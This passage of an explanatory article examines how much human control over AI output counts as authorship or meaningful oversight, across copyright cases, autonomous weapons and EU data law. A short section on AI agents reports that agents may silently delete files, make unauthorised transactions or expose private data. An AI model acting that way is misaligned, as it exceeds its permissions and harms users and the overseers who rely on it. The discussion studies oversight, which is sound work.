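# How much human control over an AI output counts as meaningful oversight

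## Why the law asks how much control a person had

Human control over an AI output is a person's power to shape, choose, change or stop what an AI system produces. The output can be a picture or a paragraph, a recommendation to refuse a loan, or an action such as sending an email or firing a weapon. Officials and judges in several fields now have to decide how much of this power a person had, because rights and liabilities depend on it, but they have no common measure. For example, the US Copyright Office takes the view that picking one picture out of twenty that a system generated does not make a person its author, but under European data protection law, a manager who picks one applicant out of twenty that a system ranked may well have made the decision herself.

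Oversight is control that a person exercises specifically to find and prevent errors or harm. A novelist who steers a text generator through forty drafts has a lot of control over the text but does not oversee it in this sense. A senior radiologist whose job is to audit the scan reports a system drafts exercises oversight, even though she has a smaller part in producing them.

### What each field uses control for

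Copyright gives exclusive rights over expression to the person who originated it. When a machine did part of the work, a person's control over the output is evidence of whether they originated the expression. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) sets the threshold at sufficient human control over a work's "expressive elements", meaning the particular words, shapes or sounds rather than the idea behind them. If nobody had that control, the output has no copyright owner.

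An autonomous weapon system can identify, select and engage targets without an operator carrying out those tasks. Human Rights Watch (2012), a campaigning organisation, called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone had built them. It argued that machines lack the human qualities that act as a check on killing civilians, and that the law loses some of its power to deter unlawful attacks if nobody can be held to account for them. Many states and campaigners now ask for "meaningful human control" over such weapons but disagree about what it involves. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) reported that UN talks in November 2026 ended without settling whether future measures will be legally binding.

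Data protection and AI laws protect people affected by decisions, such as loan applicants, patients and job candidates. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that remain despite technical safeguards.

So copyright rewards the person who had control, while the other fields protect people who had none. But in all of these fields, someone benefits if the human role looks large. An artist wants a registration, a bank wants its refusals to fall outside the rules on automated decisions, and an army wants to field a new weapon. Anyone who tests for control therefore has to expect exaggeration.

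### Four points at which a person can act

Before the system runs, someone sets the task and its limits. A user writes a prompt telling a generative AI system what to do, or a commander fixes the area and hours in which a weapon may fire. While the system runs, a person may be able to steer it, as when a driver takes the wheel back from an automated car. Once there is a result, a person can choose among versions or approve the one offered. Sign-off, a recorded approval before the output takes effect, belongs at this third point. Last, a person can stop the system or reverse what it did. Whether reversal is possible depends heavily on the subject matter, since a bank can reopen a refused application but no one can undo a missile strike.

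The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, says in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that intervention matters most before an output takes effect. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, treat a batch review of decisions that an office has not yet released as the same kind of control as live monitoring, only slower, because the reviewer can still change each decision. Once the office has sent the decisions out, the same review can improve only later ones.

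People disagree about whether limits set in advance are enough. Baum and Laux think such limits may remain workable for fast, opaque AI systems when live supervision no longer is. Human Rights Watch, in a statement to UN weapons talks in May 2025, accepted that absolute human control is unnecessary but insisted that people exercise control at the time of attack, "not long before". Its reason was that the legal test of proportionality requires a person to judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and both can change within minutes. A kill switch is not enough by itself either, because its usefulness depends on how long the operator has to use it. Part of the disagreement comes from the examples each side has in mind. An office can set a rule a year ahead that forbids a program to delete files, and lose little by it, because the facts that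 justify the rule will hardly change, but the facts that would justify an air strike may not exist that far ahead.

### Why one prompt gives different outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. Each choice affects the later ones, so two runs of the same prompt can diverge at an early word and produce different texts. Some image generators start from random visual noise, and different noise leads to a different picture. When the U.S. Copyright Office entered the same long prompt for a cat in glasses a second time, the resulting cat looked much different.

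Users can remove some of this variation. Midjourney, an image generator, lets them fix the "seed", the number that determines the starting noise, so that the same prompt produces nearly identical pictures. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes this deliberate randomness from a second kind, which comes from the computing system and remains when the deliberate kind is switched off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment that shows this second kind. Engineers set the temperature to zero, so that the model should always take the most likely token, and sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times. They got 80 different answers. All thousand responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

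The answers varied because the server was also handling other people's requests. It processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all thousand answers matched.

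Being able to repeat an output doesn't mean the user controlled it. A user who fixes the seed can get the same cat again tomorrow, but could not have predicted its colour the first time. The Copyright Office likewise says that authorship depends on "the degree of human control, rather than the predictability of the outcome". Variation also matters for oversight in practice, because a manager who tried a prompt once and liked the answer has checked only that answer, and has no guarantee about the one a customer will get next week.

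### AI agents

A chatbot produces one output in response to a query, whereas an AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions, with little step-by-step instruction. An agent asked to book a trip, for example, makes a plan, searches for flights, compares them, opens a payment page and writes to the hotel, choosing each step in light of the last. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists some of the ways this goes wrong: agents may silently delete files, carry out unauthorised financial transactions or make private data public. An error early in a plan carries through into later steps. Developers cannot test every sequence of actions beforehand, because people use agents to avoid having to specify those sequences.

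All four points of control exist for an agent, and they recur with every action, because each action is an output that a person could in principle limit, steer, approve or undo. Many agents pause at certain steps to ask for permission. Mitchell and colleagues observe that this gives the user two jobs at once, getting her own work done through the agent and supervising it. The issue extends beyond hospitals and armies, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) anticipates a growing amount of such supervision in less critical tasks.

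### In, on and out of the loop

A person's place in an automated process is usually described in relation to a loop, and the best-known definitions come from the weapons debate. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes a 2012 Human Rights Watch report in which a human is in the loop when robots can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". A human is on the loop when the robot acts under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and out of the loop when the robot acts without any human input. The same report classed some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because their supervision was too limited to matter, so the labels were imprecise from the beginning.

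These terms have since spread to other fields and loosened further. Baum and Laux found computer scientists using "human in the loop" both for an annotator who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose a cleaner test, which amounts to asking what happens if the person does nothing. If no output can take effect, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the output goes ahead but the person could have prevented or altered it, she is on the loop and works as a switch. An older and influential scale of automation ranks "the computer acts if the human approves" just one step of machine authority below "the human has a limited time to veto". Under Baum and Laux's test, the person's role differs in kind between the two, because doing nothing blocks the action in the first case and permits it in the second.

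One person can have different kinds of control over the same system. An automated car may change lanes only if the driver confirms, choose its own route unless she objects, and brake in an emergency before she could react. She has at most some advance control over the braking, if she can adjust how sensitive it is.

Mandatory sign-off is a gate, however routine it has become, but Baum and Laux deny that a gate amounts to oversight. In their view, someone who must click "approve" for every decision, and does so without judgment, is part of the process. An overseer is a person outside the process who is prepared to intervene and in a position to do so. This definition is stricter than ordinary speech, in which a loan officer who reads every file and refuses the bad ones oversees the system. Baum and Laux can say that she fills both roles, though they warn that running a process makes it harder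 to keep a critical distance from it.

### Causing, changing, understanding, answering

Much confusion about control comes from failing to distinguish four relations between a person and an output. A person may have caused the output, in the sense that it would not have come about without her. She may have been able to change it. She may have understood it well enough to tell whether it was wrong. And she may have to answer for it to a court, an employer or the person it harmed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes intervention depend on both the second and the third, because an overseer needs the understanding to see that something is wrong and the causal influence to do something about it. It describes badly designed oversight as leaving people with the responsibility but without the agency to prevent harm.

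England's 2020 school grades show this separation. Ofqual, the exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise pupils' grades based on their schools' past results. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students fared worst, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). The EDPS counts simple rule-based programs, as well as AI, as automated decision-making. Ofqual caused the grades by adopting and running the formula, and as the regulator it had to answer for them. Its External Advisory Group could observe but not change how the formula worked. The Royal Statistical Society had the expertise to examine the method and offered to help, but faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

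Suppose Ofqual had required the advisory group to sign the results before release, with no right to refuse. The group would have become a cause of every grade, because nothing could go out without its signature, and it would have shared the blame. But it would have gained no power to raise any grade. This is nominal sign-off, meaning approval by someone who lacks the time, knowledge or authority to decide otherwise.

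### Threshold and blame

A single coherent threshold for sufficient human control is hard to set, starting with the choice of what to measure. A rule based on a person's place in the process is easy to apply, but a perfunctory check will satisfy it. A rule based on results is harder to satisfy superficially. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether harms become rarer and less severe, but Baum and Laux admit that nobody has a ground truth for "safe enough", and a reduction in harm has no obvious bearing on who wrote a poem. Even within data protection the threshold varies, since the EDPS (2026) asks for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter arrangements where it is low.

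The other question is whether sign-off gives real oversight or only shifts blame. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase "human in the loop" suggests a safety it should not, and that it does not fit the kinds of decision system that now dominate in practice. The paper compares loose use of the phrase with greenwashing, because it shows a system in the best possible light and obscures what happens in it. The EDPS also warns against using a human to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. Sign-off can still help, because nothing proceeds until a person acts, and a person who expects to answer for a mistake has a reason to look for it. But that person is also subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other evidence shows it is wrong. No one can tell from the signature alone whether the signer looked for mistakes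 or deferred to the machine, because it does not show how long the signer had to read or whether anyone would have accepted a refusal.

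## Copyright: does writing prompts make a person the author?

The U.S. Copyright Office, which registers claims to copyright, concluded in its January 2025 report that writing prompts does not by itself make a person the author of an output, because "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control", at least with "current generally available technology". But courts interpret the Copyright Act for themselves, and *Allen v. Perlmutter*, the lawsuit that tests this conclusion most directly, was still undecided in June 2026.

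### Ideas and expression

Copyright doesn't protect ideas, so anyone may paint a cat in a robe reading the Sunday paper. A painter owns only her own version of it: the cat's markings and pose, the fold of the paper, the way the light falls. In a 1989 dispute over a commissioned sculpture, the Supreme Court described an author as the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". Under *Feist*, a 1991 Supreme Court case, the expression needs only slight creativity, but hard work alone doesn't qualify.

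The Office's test of control over expressive elements follows from these rules. Copyright covers only the elements that a person determined, a limit lawyers call the human authorship requirement. A beautiful and original picture can fail to meet it if the originality came from the machine.

### Why a prompt counts as an idea

To decide who determined the expression, the Copyright Office drew on older disputes between people who gave instructions and people who carried them out. In one, a woman told programmers what her company's software should do and how it should sort data, but wrote none of the code. In another, a home builder gave a contractor a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings. Neither qualified as an author, but a man who assembled a set of maps and told a printer in detail how to combine them did, because only "simple transcription" remained for the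 printer. Someone who hands over the execution of a work can still be its author only if that execution is "rote or mechanical".

Image generators add details that the prompt doesn't specify and can leave out ones that it does. Google's Gemini left out the "highly detailed wood" requested in the Office's long prompt for a cat in glasses. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, colouring, size or pose, so Gemini supplied them. It also drew a human hand holding the newspaper, which wasn't in the prompt. Some systems rewrite the user's prompt before acting on it, which adds another step between the user's words and the image.

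Universal Music Group, in comments to the Office, compared the prompter to someone who asks a musician friend for "a pretty love song in a major key" and then claims to have co-written it. The comparison explains why the person asking is not the author. But the friend would own that song, while nobody owns the generated one, because a machine cannot be an author.

Other commenters, the law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag, told the Office that a person should be the author of an output if her instructions are detailed enough for it to reflect her original conception. In *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*, the copyright lawyer Sookman (2025) argued that the Office was wrong to treat prompts only as unprotected ideas. A novelist can win a copyright case against someone who took her plot, mood and pace, even if that person copied none of her sentences.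 So if a writer puts a detailed, original plot into a prompt and the system returns a story that follows it, she should have rights in the plot as it appears in that story, even if the system generated every word.

The Office accepts in its report that a creative prompt may itself be protected by copyright. It also accepts that authors keep their rights in material they feed into a system if that material remains perceptible in the output. On the latter basis it registered *Rose Enigma*, for which the artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask-like face with roses by hand and had an AI system turn it into a realistic picture. The registration covers the drawn features that are still visible, but not the lighting and three-dimensional rendering the system added. The Office refused to register *Suryast*, a photograph that an AI program had restyled after Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, because the output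 did not clearly show the photographer's own work.

The Office calls such material an "expressive input" and distinguishes it from a prompt that only describes what the user wants. This distinction is fairly easy to apply to pictures, because a drawing is clearly different from a description of one. It is much harder to apply to text, because a three-page outline of a story describes the desired result and may also supply part of it. Sookman's objection is therefore strongest for long prompts that produce prose, and weakest for the short picture prompts that the Office mainly discussed.

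### Varying outputs and repeated prompts

The Office takes the variation between outputs of the same prompt as further evidence that users lack control. The variation matters only as a sign of how much the prompt left open, because predictability is not the Office's test. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's brief in the Allen case, describes twelve pictures that Midjourney produced from the words "celadon owl pitcher". All twelve show a green ceramic jug shaped like an owl, but the form of the jug, the shade of green and the colour of the eyes vary widely. The prompt supplied the idea that the pictures share, while the model and its random starting noise determined the rest.

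The Copyright Office compares revising a prompt and submitting it again to "re-rolling" the dice. In its view, the user gets more outputs to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them, and the picture she keeps reflects her acceptance of the system's interpretation. The hours she spent make no difference, because *Feist* held that effort alone does not make a work copyrightable.

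Some commenters replied that a user can become the author by adopting a result she likes. They could point to a 1951 opinion in which an appeals court suggested that an engraver whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder might adopt the accidental variation as his own. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, answered that a shopper who goes into a gallery wanting a picture of an elephant at sunset, and finds one, has not painted it. The engraver, unlike the shopper, made the variation with his own hand. The Office made a similar point about Jackson Pollock, who didn't control exactly where the paint landed but chose the colours, the number of layers and the placement of each addition, and used his own body to carry out those choices.

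The dice comparison fits a user who resubmits the same prompt, but it fits less well when she changes the wording. Adding "seen from below, at dusk" makes some pictures more likely and others less likely, much like loading the dice. According to Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Allen argues that his prompts were deliberate steps towards an image he had in mind. Sookman likewise thinks that a user who keeps rejecting outputs until one matches her intention may have enough control for a thin copyright. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Office Report on Authorship & AI (PDF)* (2025) expresses doubt that repeated prompting can be separated from the selecting and editing that the Office is willing to credit.

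In the Allen case, the government replied that the record contained no evidence that his first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th. That may be true of the software, but the earlier attempts could still have taught Allen what to write. He could only apply what he learned by writing another text prompt, though. Revising prompts can greatly narrow the range of likely pictures and still leave the system to determine the lines and colours of the one he keeps.

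### Would more obedient systems change the result?

The Copyright Office limited its finding to current technology. In its full report, it says that a different conclusion may be warranted if users gain more control over expressive elements, but that better automatic rewriting of prompts could leave users with less control than they have now.

A system that followed instructions more closely would fix only one of the two faults in the cat picture. It would have included the wood, but it would still have had to choose the breed, because the prompt didn't mention one. A very capable system might fill such gaps so well that the user never noticed leaving them. Following instructions more closely would therefore add little to the user's claim to authorship if her prompt is short, but more if it is long. If she specifies a detail and the system reliably delivers it, she begins to resemble the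 man with the maps, at least for that detail. In the extreme case, a person who dictates a poem to a system that types it out is plainly the poet.

How people work with these systems may matter more than how closely the systems follow prompts. Newer image models let a user keep a picture and ask in plain English for a single change. In its brief, the Copyright Office says that the Allen case does not concern these models, which date from early 2025, and stresses that Allen could only accept a whole image or reject it and try again. The dice comparison is much weaker for someone who keeps the cat and moves the newspaper, because each round starts from the last result and her choices accumulate. She still leaves the drawing to the machine, so she might have a claim to the arrangement but not to the rendering. The Office already accepts that tools for reworking chosen parts of an image can give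 a user enough control for authorship in some cases.

### *Thaler v. Perlmutter*

US courts have so far ruled on an easier case, in which the applicant claimed to have contributed nothing. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register the image *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named his system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The Copyright Office refused. A district court upheld the refusal in 2023, and so did the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in March 2025.

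The appeal court held that the Copyright Act protects only work "authored in the first instance by a human being", basing its decision on the wording of the statute. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, some rights pass to a widow, widower or children when the author dies, and an application must state the author's nationality or domicile. These provisions make no sense for a machine. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). The ruling remains in force, but a refusal to hear a case does not endorse the appeal court's reasoning.

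*Thaler* leaves open how much a person must contribute, because Thaler had told the Office that the machine created the image "autonomously". He later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but he had waived that argument before the Office, so the appeal court declined to consider it. The court also did not decide whether the Constitution, as well as the Act, requires a human author. If only the Act does, Congress could protect machine-made works through ordinary legislation. The ruling prevents anyone from naming a machine as the author, but a person could still claim authorship based on her prompts, whether she wrote one or six hundred.

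### *Allen v. Perlmutter*

In 2022 Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won an art prize at a state fair. That September he applied to register the picture's copyright, naming himself as sole author and not mentioning AI. The picture had attracted national press coverage, however, and an examiner wrote to ask how he had made it.

Allen said he had entered text prompts at least 624 times, according to the Copyright Office's brief. Each time, Midjourney returned a grid of four images, or about 2,500 candidates in total. He chose one, used a "variations" feature to get four more like it, and accepted one of those. Then he enlarged it, used Photoshop to "beautify" it and correct flaws, and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI. He refused to disclose the prompts, saying that this would be like explaining a magic trick. He listed only the kinds of thing they covered,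 such as subject, tone, colours, composition and era.

This secrecy probably hurt his case. He argues that the picture realises his conception, but without the prompts nobody can check which parts of it he asked for. The Office turned instead to Midjourney's guidance for users. There the company warned that the system did not understand grammar or sentence structure as people do, so a prompt for a party with "no cake" would probably produce an image with a cake. It also warned that the system would randomise anything users left out.

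The Office's examiner agreed that Allen had added "new creative authorship" to the generated image, and offered to consider registering that contribution if he excluded Midjourney's material from his claim. A publisher who adds an introduction and illustrations to an out-of-copyright novel has to exclude the novel's text in the same way, and a brief statement is enough. Allen found the requirement "troubling" and declined, because he wanted rights in the whole picture. After the Office refused his two requests for reconsideration, he sued in September 2024.

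Allen filed a motion for summary judgment, a request to decide the case without a trial, on 25 August 2025, according to Artificial Inventor's *Allen v Perlmutter*. Edward Lee, a law professor, filed a brief supporting him on 3 September. Allen argued that the law requires very little creativity and that a prize-winning picture easily has enough. He also argued that an author need not physically make a work, and that copyright has long protected "luck-based creation".

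The government answered on 16 January 2026 and conceded that authors may use machines, that they need not make the work with their own hands, and that randomness does not by itself rule out copyright. It objected that most of the picture's creativity wasn't Allen's, though it had never found the picture insufficiently creative. It quoted Allen's statement that he "refined this idea over 600 times" and put the word "idea" in italics. It also used his admission that picking out a shell on a beach may not make a person its owner.

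A clear win for either side might not settle whether writing prompts can make a person the author in general. The court would almost certainly have to discuss prompts to uphold the refusal, because Allen had to disclaim the Midjourney image only if he was not its author. But it could limit its ruling to the 2022 software and to Allen's own prompts, which nobody else has seen. It must also defer to the Office's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. The government says that if Allen wins, the court can only send his application back to be reconsidered. The case is before Judge William Martinez in Colorado, and Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* listed no coverage of a ruling as of June 2026.

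### The comparison with photography

Allen relies on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, an 1884 Supreme Court decision. A lithographic company had copied Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde and argued that a photograph has no author because a machine makes it. The Court disagreed, holding that Congress could protect photographs "so far as they are representatives of original intellectual conceptions of the author". Allen argues that he too had a conception that a machine made visible.

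But the Court also examined what Sarony had done. He had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, set the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted. He had therefore put most of what would appear in the picture in front of the camera before the shutter opened. A prompter, by contrast, describes a scene that doesn't yet exist, and the generator determines how it looks. *Sarony*'s facts therefore favour the government, even if some of the opinion's language favours Allen.

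Allen also cited a law review article that claims Sarony left the staging and the camera to assistants. If that is right, Sarony also worked by giving instructions in the founding example of photographic authorship. The government replied that the Court did not consider any such help. Sarony could also have corrected an assistant before the exposure, whereas Allen saw how Midjourney had rendered his prompts only when the image was finished.

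Most photographers do far less than Sarony. A tourist who points a phone at a church arranges nothing, and someone who leaves a camera in a forest does not know which animal will walk past. The Copyright Office says that copyright in a nature photograph rests mainly on the angle, location, speed and exposure that the photographer chose. Copyright in a photograph can also be narrow. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures*, an appeals court held that a photographer's copyright did not cover the piggyback pose of a father and daughter, their clothes, or the church and blue sky behind them.

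*Harney* undermines Allen's claim to the whole picture, since it shows that a photographer cannot claim everything in a photograph. But it also suggests that a modest amount of control can support a modest right, and the Office refuses Allen even that in the Midjourney image. He says that he specified the composition and the use of colour. If the software had followed such instructions reliably, it would be hard to explain why the tourist gets some protection for her choice of angle and he gets none. However, the tourist changes the angle directly by moving her phone, while a user who typed "from a low angle" into Midjourney in 2022 could not know whether the image would follow that instruction until it appeared.

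### China, Japan and the United Kingdom

In *Li v. Liu*, decided in November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court recognised a person who had prompted an image generator as the author of the resulting picture. National Law Review's *USCO Releases Part 2 of its Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the plaintiff refined the picture in Stable Diffusion with more than 150 prompts and later adjustments. The court treated the prompts as evidence of control and creativity. It reasoned that people who generate pictures are using a tool, and that copyright should encourage them to create with the latest tools. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the US Copyright Office, drew the opposite conclusion from copyright's purpose. In *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), she said that protecting expression determined by a machine would undermine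 the law's constitutional goals.

Another Chinese court, the Zhangjiagang People's Court in Jiangsu province, later refused to protect pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs that a designer had generated with Midjourney, because the designer could not produce records showing enough individual choice in the process. The two decisions are compatible if the outcome depends on evidence. In that case, a user who keeps a log of her prompts and revisions may succeed, and Allen might well have lost in China too because he would not show his.

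Under Japan's official guidelines of May 2024, the answer also depends on the individual case. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's survey, the relevant factors include the amount and content of the user's instructions and the number of attempts. The Office itself gives no weight to the number of attempts. South Korea is closer to the American position. Its guidance requires a creative contribution to the "expressive form", and if a person alters an AI output, copyright protects only the altered part.

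The United Kingdom has a rule for works without a human author. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever undertook the "arrangements necessary" for its creation. Hong Kong, New Zealand and India have similar statutes, according to National Law Review. A claimant under this rule does not have to prove control over the expression, so a prompter who fails the American test could still own the copyright.

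The company that trained and runs the model might also claim to be the author, because its work and the user's prompt both look like necessary arrangements. In *Nova v. Mazooma*, a 2006 case about an arcade pool game, the English High Court held that the person who had designed and programmed the game made the arrangements for the images on the screen, and that the player did not. Someone who writes a detailed prompt contributes more to a picture than a player does to a frame of a game, but it is unclear how much more she needs to contribute. The rule may also be abolished, an option the UK government included in a consultation it opened in December 2024. Without the rule, a British prompter would have to prove that she was an author in the ordinary sense, as Allen is trying to do in Colorado.

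## Copyright: choosing, arranging and editing AI output

The US Copyright Office says that prompts alone do not make a person an output's author, but that she can gain rights through other work she does before or after the system runs. She might arrange several outputs into a book, repaint part of one, or give the system her own drawing that remains visible in the result. Her rights cover only what she contributed. By January 2025, the Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material on these terms.

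### Selecting and arranging several outputs

An editor who chooses fifty old poems for an anthology can own the choice and the order without owning any of the poems. Lawyers call such a book a compilation, and *Feist* limits what its maker can claim. Rural, a Kansas telephone company, sued Feist, a publisher that had copied listings from Rural's directory. The Supreme Court ruled for Feist because nobody owns names and telephone numbers, and Rural had simply listed its subscribers alphabetically, which took no creativity. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Registration of Claims to Copyright* (2012), a policy statement on compilations, quotes the Court's warning that not every selection or arrangement "will pass muster".

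Someone who makes a book of AI pictures therefore has to show at least slight creativity in how she chose or ordered them. If she prints every picture in the order the system produced them, she will probably fail for the same reason as Rural. The Office also generally refuses to register a compilation of only two or three elements. If she succeeds, a rival cannot legally copy her sequence but can reuse any single picture from it.

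South Korea's guidance also lets a person register AI outputs as a compilation if she selected and rearranged them creatively. According to a report that the US Copyright Office cites, South Korea registered an AI-generated film, *AI Suro's Wife*, in December 2023 because of the human editing.

### Picking one output from many

The Copyright Office agrees with the Kernochan Center, a copyright research centre at Columbia University, that "selection of a single output is not itself a creative act".

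Compilation law supports the Office here. An anthology editor's right covers the selection and arrangement of the poems, so another publisher can print any one of them without infringing that right. A single picture is not part of a collection, so a right in its "selection" would in practice be a right in the picture itself, which the user did not make. The law professors Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo, whom the Office quotes, add that if adopting a finished output were enough for authorship, copyright would give adopters rights in ideas.

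Photography is only an apparent counterexample, because a photographer's copyright does not depend on choosing which frame to publish. A sports photographer may take two thousand frames at a match and publish one, and finding that one may be the most skilled part of her work, but she also owns the copyright in the 1,999 she rejected. If a newspaper's picture editor chooses the frame instead, the editor gains no share of the copyright. In *Mannion v. Coors Brewing Company*, a dispute over a photograph of a basketball star, Judge Kaplan (2005) located originality in how a photographer renders the subject, when she takes the picture and what she sets up in front of the camera, all of which happens before anyone looks through the frames.

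The comparison with photography is still awkward for the Office, because courts require so little creativity from photographers. Adian (2022), in *Merging Photography's Copyright*, found that lower courts treat nearly every photograph that reaches them as copyrightable. Szynol (2025) describes a dispute over the Netflix series *Tiger King* in which courts found creativity in a video that the operator had made by leaving a camera running on a tripod. The trial court pointed to the angle, lighting and framing. A person can therefore own the copyright in hours of footage recorded after walking away from the camera, but cannot gain copyright in a generated picture by studying hundreds and choosing the best one.

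Szynol thinks the courts are too generous because protecting such footage keeps it from people who would make something new with it. Kaiser, Song and Frankel (2025), in *Reconciling Copyright Originality for Photography and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, start from the principle that copyright in both technologies requires creative choices that show in the work. Applied strictly, this principle would deny some photographers their rights, but it would not help someone who only picks which AI-generated picture people see, because that choice determines nothing in the picture.

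Japan's guidelines, by contrast, list the user's selection among several outputs as one factor in deciding whether she has a copyright.

### *Zarya of the Dawn*

The first important American decision on arrangement concerned an 18-page graphic novel by Kris Kashtanova, the artist who later made *Rose Enigma*. Kashtanova wrote the text and generated the pictures with Midjourney. The Copyright Office registered the book on 15 September 2022, according to Cooley's *US Copyright Office Grants Limited Registration for AI-Generated Graphic Novel* (2023). The application called it a "comic book" and did not mention AI. Soon afterwards the Office learned from Kashtanova's social media posts how the pictures were made and reopened the case, according to Mondaq's *US Copyright Office Partially Allows Registration of Work Having AI-Generated Images*.

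Kashtanova argued mainly that the pictures were human work because Midjourney is a tool, like Photoshop, and as a fallback that the book was a compilation. On 21 February 2023 the Office rejected the main argument and accepted the fallback. It found that Kashtanova had "selected, refined, cropped, positioned, framed, and arranged" the images to tell the story, as Tech Policy Press' *Potential Implications of US Copyright Office Determination on AI-Generated Work* reports. These were creative choices about which images to use and where to put them on each page.

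The Office cancelled the registration and issued a narrower one. Knowing Machines' *Registration of "Zarya of the Dawn"* states that the new registration covers the "text" and the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of that text and the AI-generated artwork. Under the Office's view, anyone may copy a picture of Zarya from the book onto a poster, but reprinting a whole page would copy Kashtanova's protected words and arrangement. The lack of protection for individual pictures is a serious gap for a graphic novelist, because the look of a character is often what other people most want to copy.

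### *A Single Piece of American Cheese*

Two years after *Zarya*, where the arrangement spanned eighteen pages, the Office accepted an arrangement within a single picture. Kent Keirsey, head of the image-generation software company Invoke, made the picture to test what the Office would register. It shows a face like a stained-glass window, with a third eye, golden hair and a slice of half-melted cheese on its head.

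Keirsey began with an image generated from a prompt, then used inpainting, in which the user marks an area of a picture and the system generates new content for that area only. Each time, he chose an area, had the system produce several versions, and kept one. He made roughly 35 such edits, according to PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* (2025). Every visible part of the finished picture came from the model.

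The Office refused the application in August 2024 because the picture lacked human authorship. Invoke then sent a time-lapse video of the editing and an explanation of Keirsey's part in it, and the Office registered the picture on 30 January 2025, the day after it published its report on AI and authorship. Invoke (2025) claimed rights in the selection, coordination and arrangement of the inpainted components, but not in any individual component, so others may copy the slice of cheese but not the whole composition. The company owns those rights as Keirsey's employer.

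Keirsey ended each edit by picking one output from several, which is the act the Office dismisses. But he also controlled where each patch went, and his choices accumulated, so that the thirty-fifth joined the earlier ones in the same picture. By contrast, when Jason Allen accepted one Midjourney image out of thousands, the images he rejected left no trace in it. Lamansky, in *AI-Generated Art*, compares Keirsey's picture to a collage of old photographs, whose maker can own the collage without owning the photographs.

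The Office's report had already described a similar tool in Midjourney. The user generates a picture of a trail through a meadow, draws around the trail, changes the word "trail" to "stream" in the prompt, and gets a new set of pictures in which only that region differs. The Office distinguishes such tools from "prompts alone" because they let the user control the selection and placement of individual elements.

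Edward Lee, the law professor who supported Allen in court, welcomed the registration but rejects this distinction. In *AI-generated image received copyright registration* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025), he points out that inpainting also works by prompts, so the Office should ask only whether a person made a minimally creative selection or arrangement, by whatever means. The user does write a prompt for each patch, but separately marks the area to be filled, which fixes the position of an element much as a collagist would. A user who only types "cheese on top of the head" can't be sure that the system will put it there.

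Patry (2025), in *Cheese and AI*, is sceptical for another reason. He compared the first generated image with the registered one and saw "not much difference", and he notes that the edits took only ten minutes. The time should not matter, because quick work can be original. The resemblance matters more because, by the Office's own reasoning, nobody owns the first image, so anyone can freely use a picture very similar to the registered one.

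The registration, which Invoke called a "landmark ruling", is an administrative decision about one picture, and no court has to follow it. A defendant could still argue that 35 patches do not amount to an original arrangement.

### Changing an output by hand

A person can also draw, paint or write over an output. She must show that her changes are original enough under *Feist*, and her copyright covers only those changes. The Office treats them much like a publisher's additions to an old novel. Correcting a few typing errors in a generated essay would not give her any copyright. If she rewrites half of the paragraphs, she owns the new sentences, and anyone copying from the essay has to work out which sentences are hers.

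This kind of claim is stronger than Keirsey's in one respect. Keirsey can stop others from reproducing his combination of parts, but not from taking any one part. Someone who paints a scarf onto a generated bird owns the copyright in the scarf, so a person who copies only the scarf still infringes.

### Supplying one's own work

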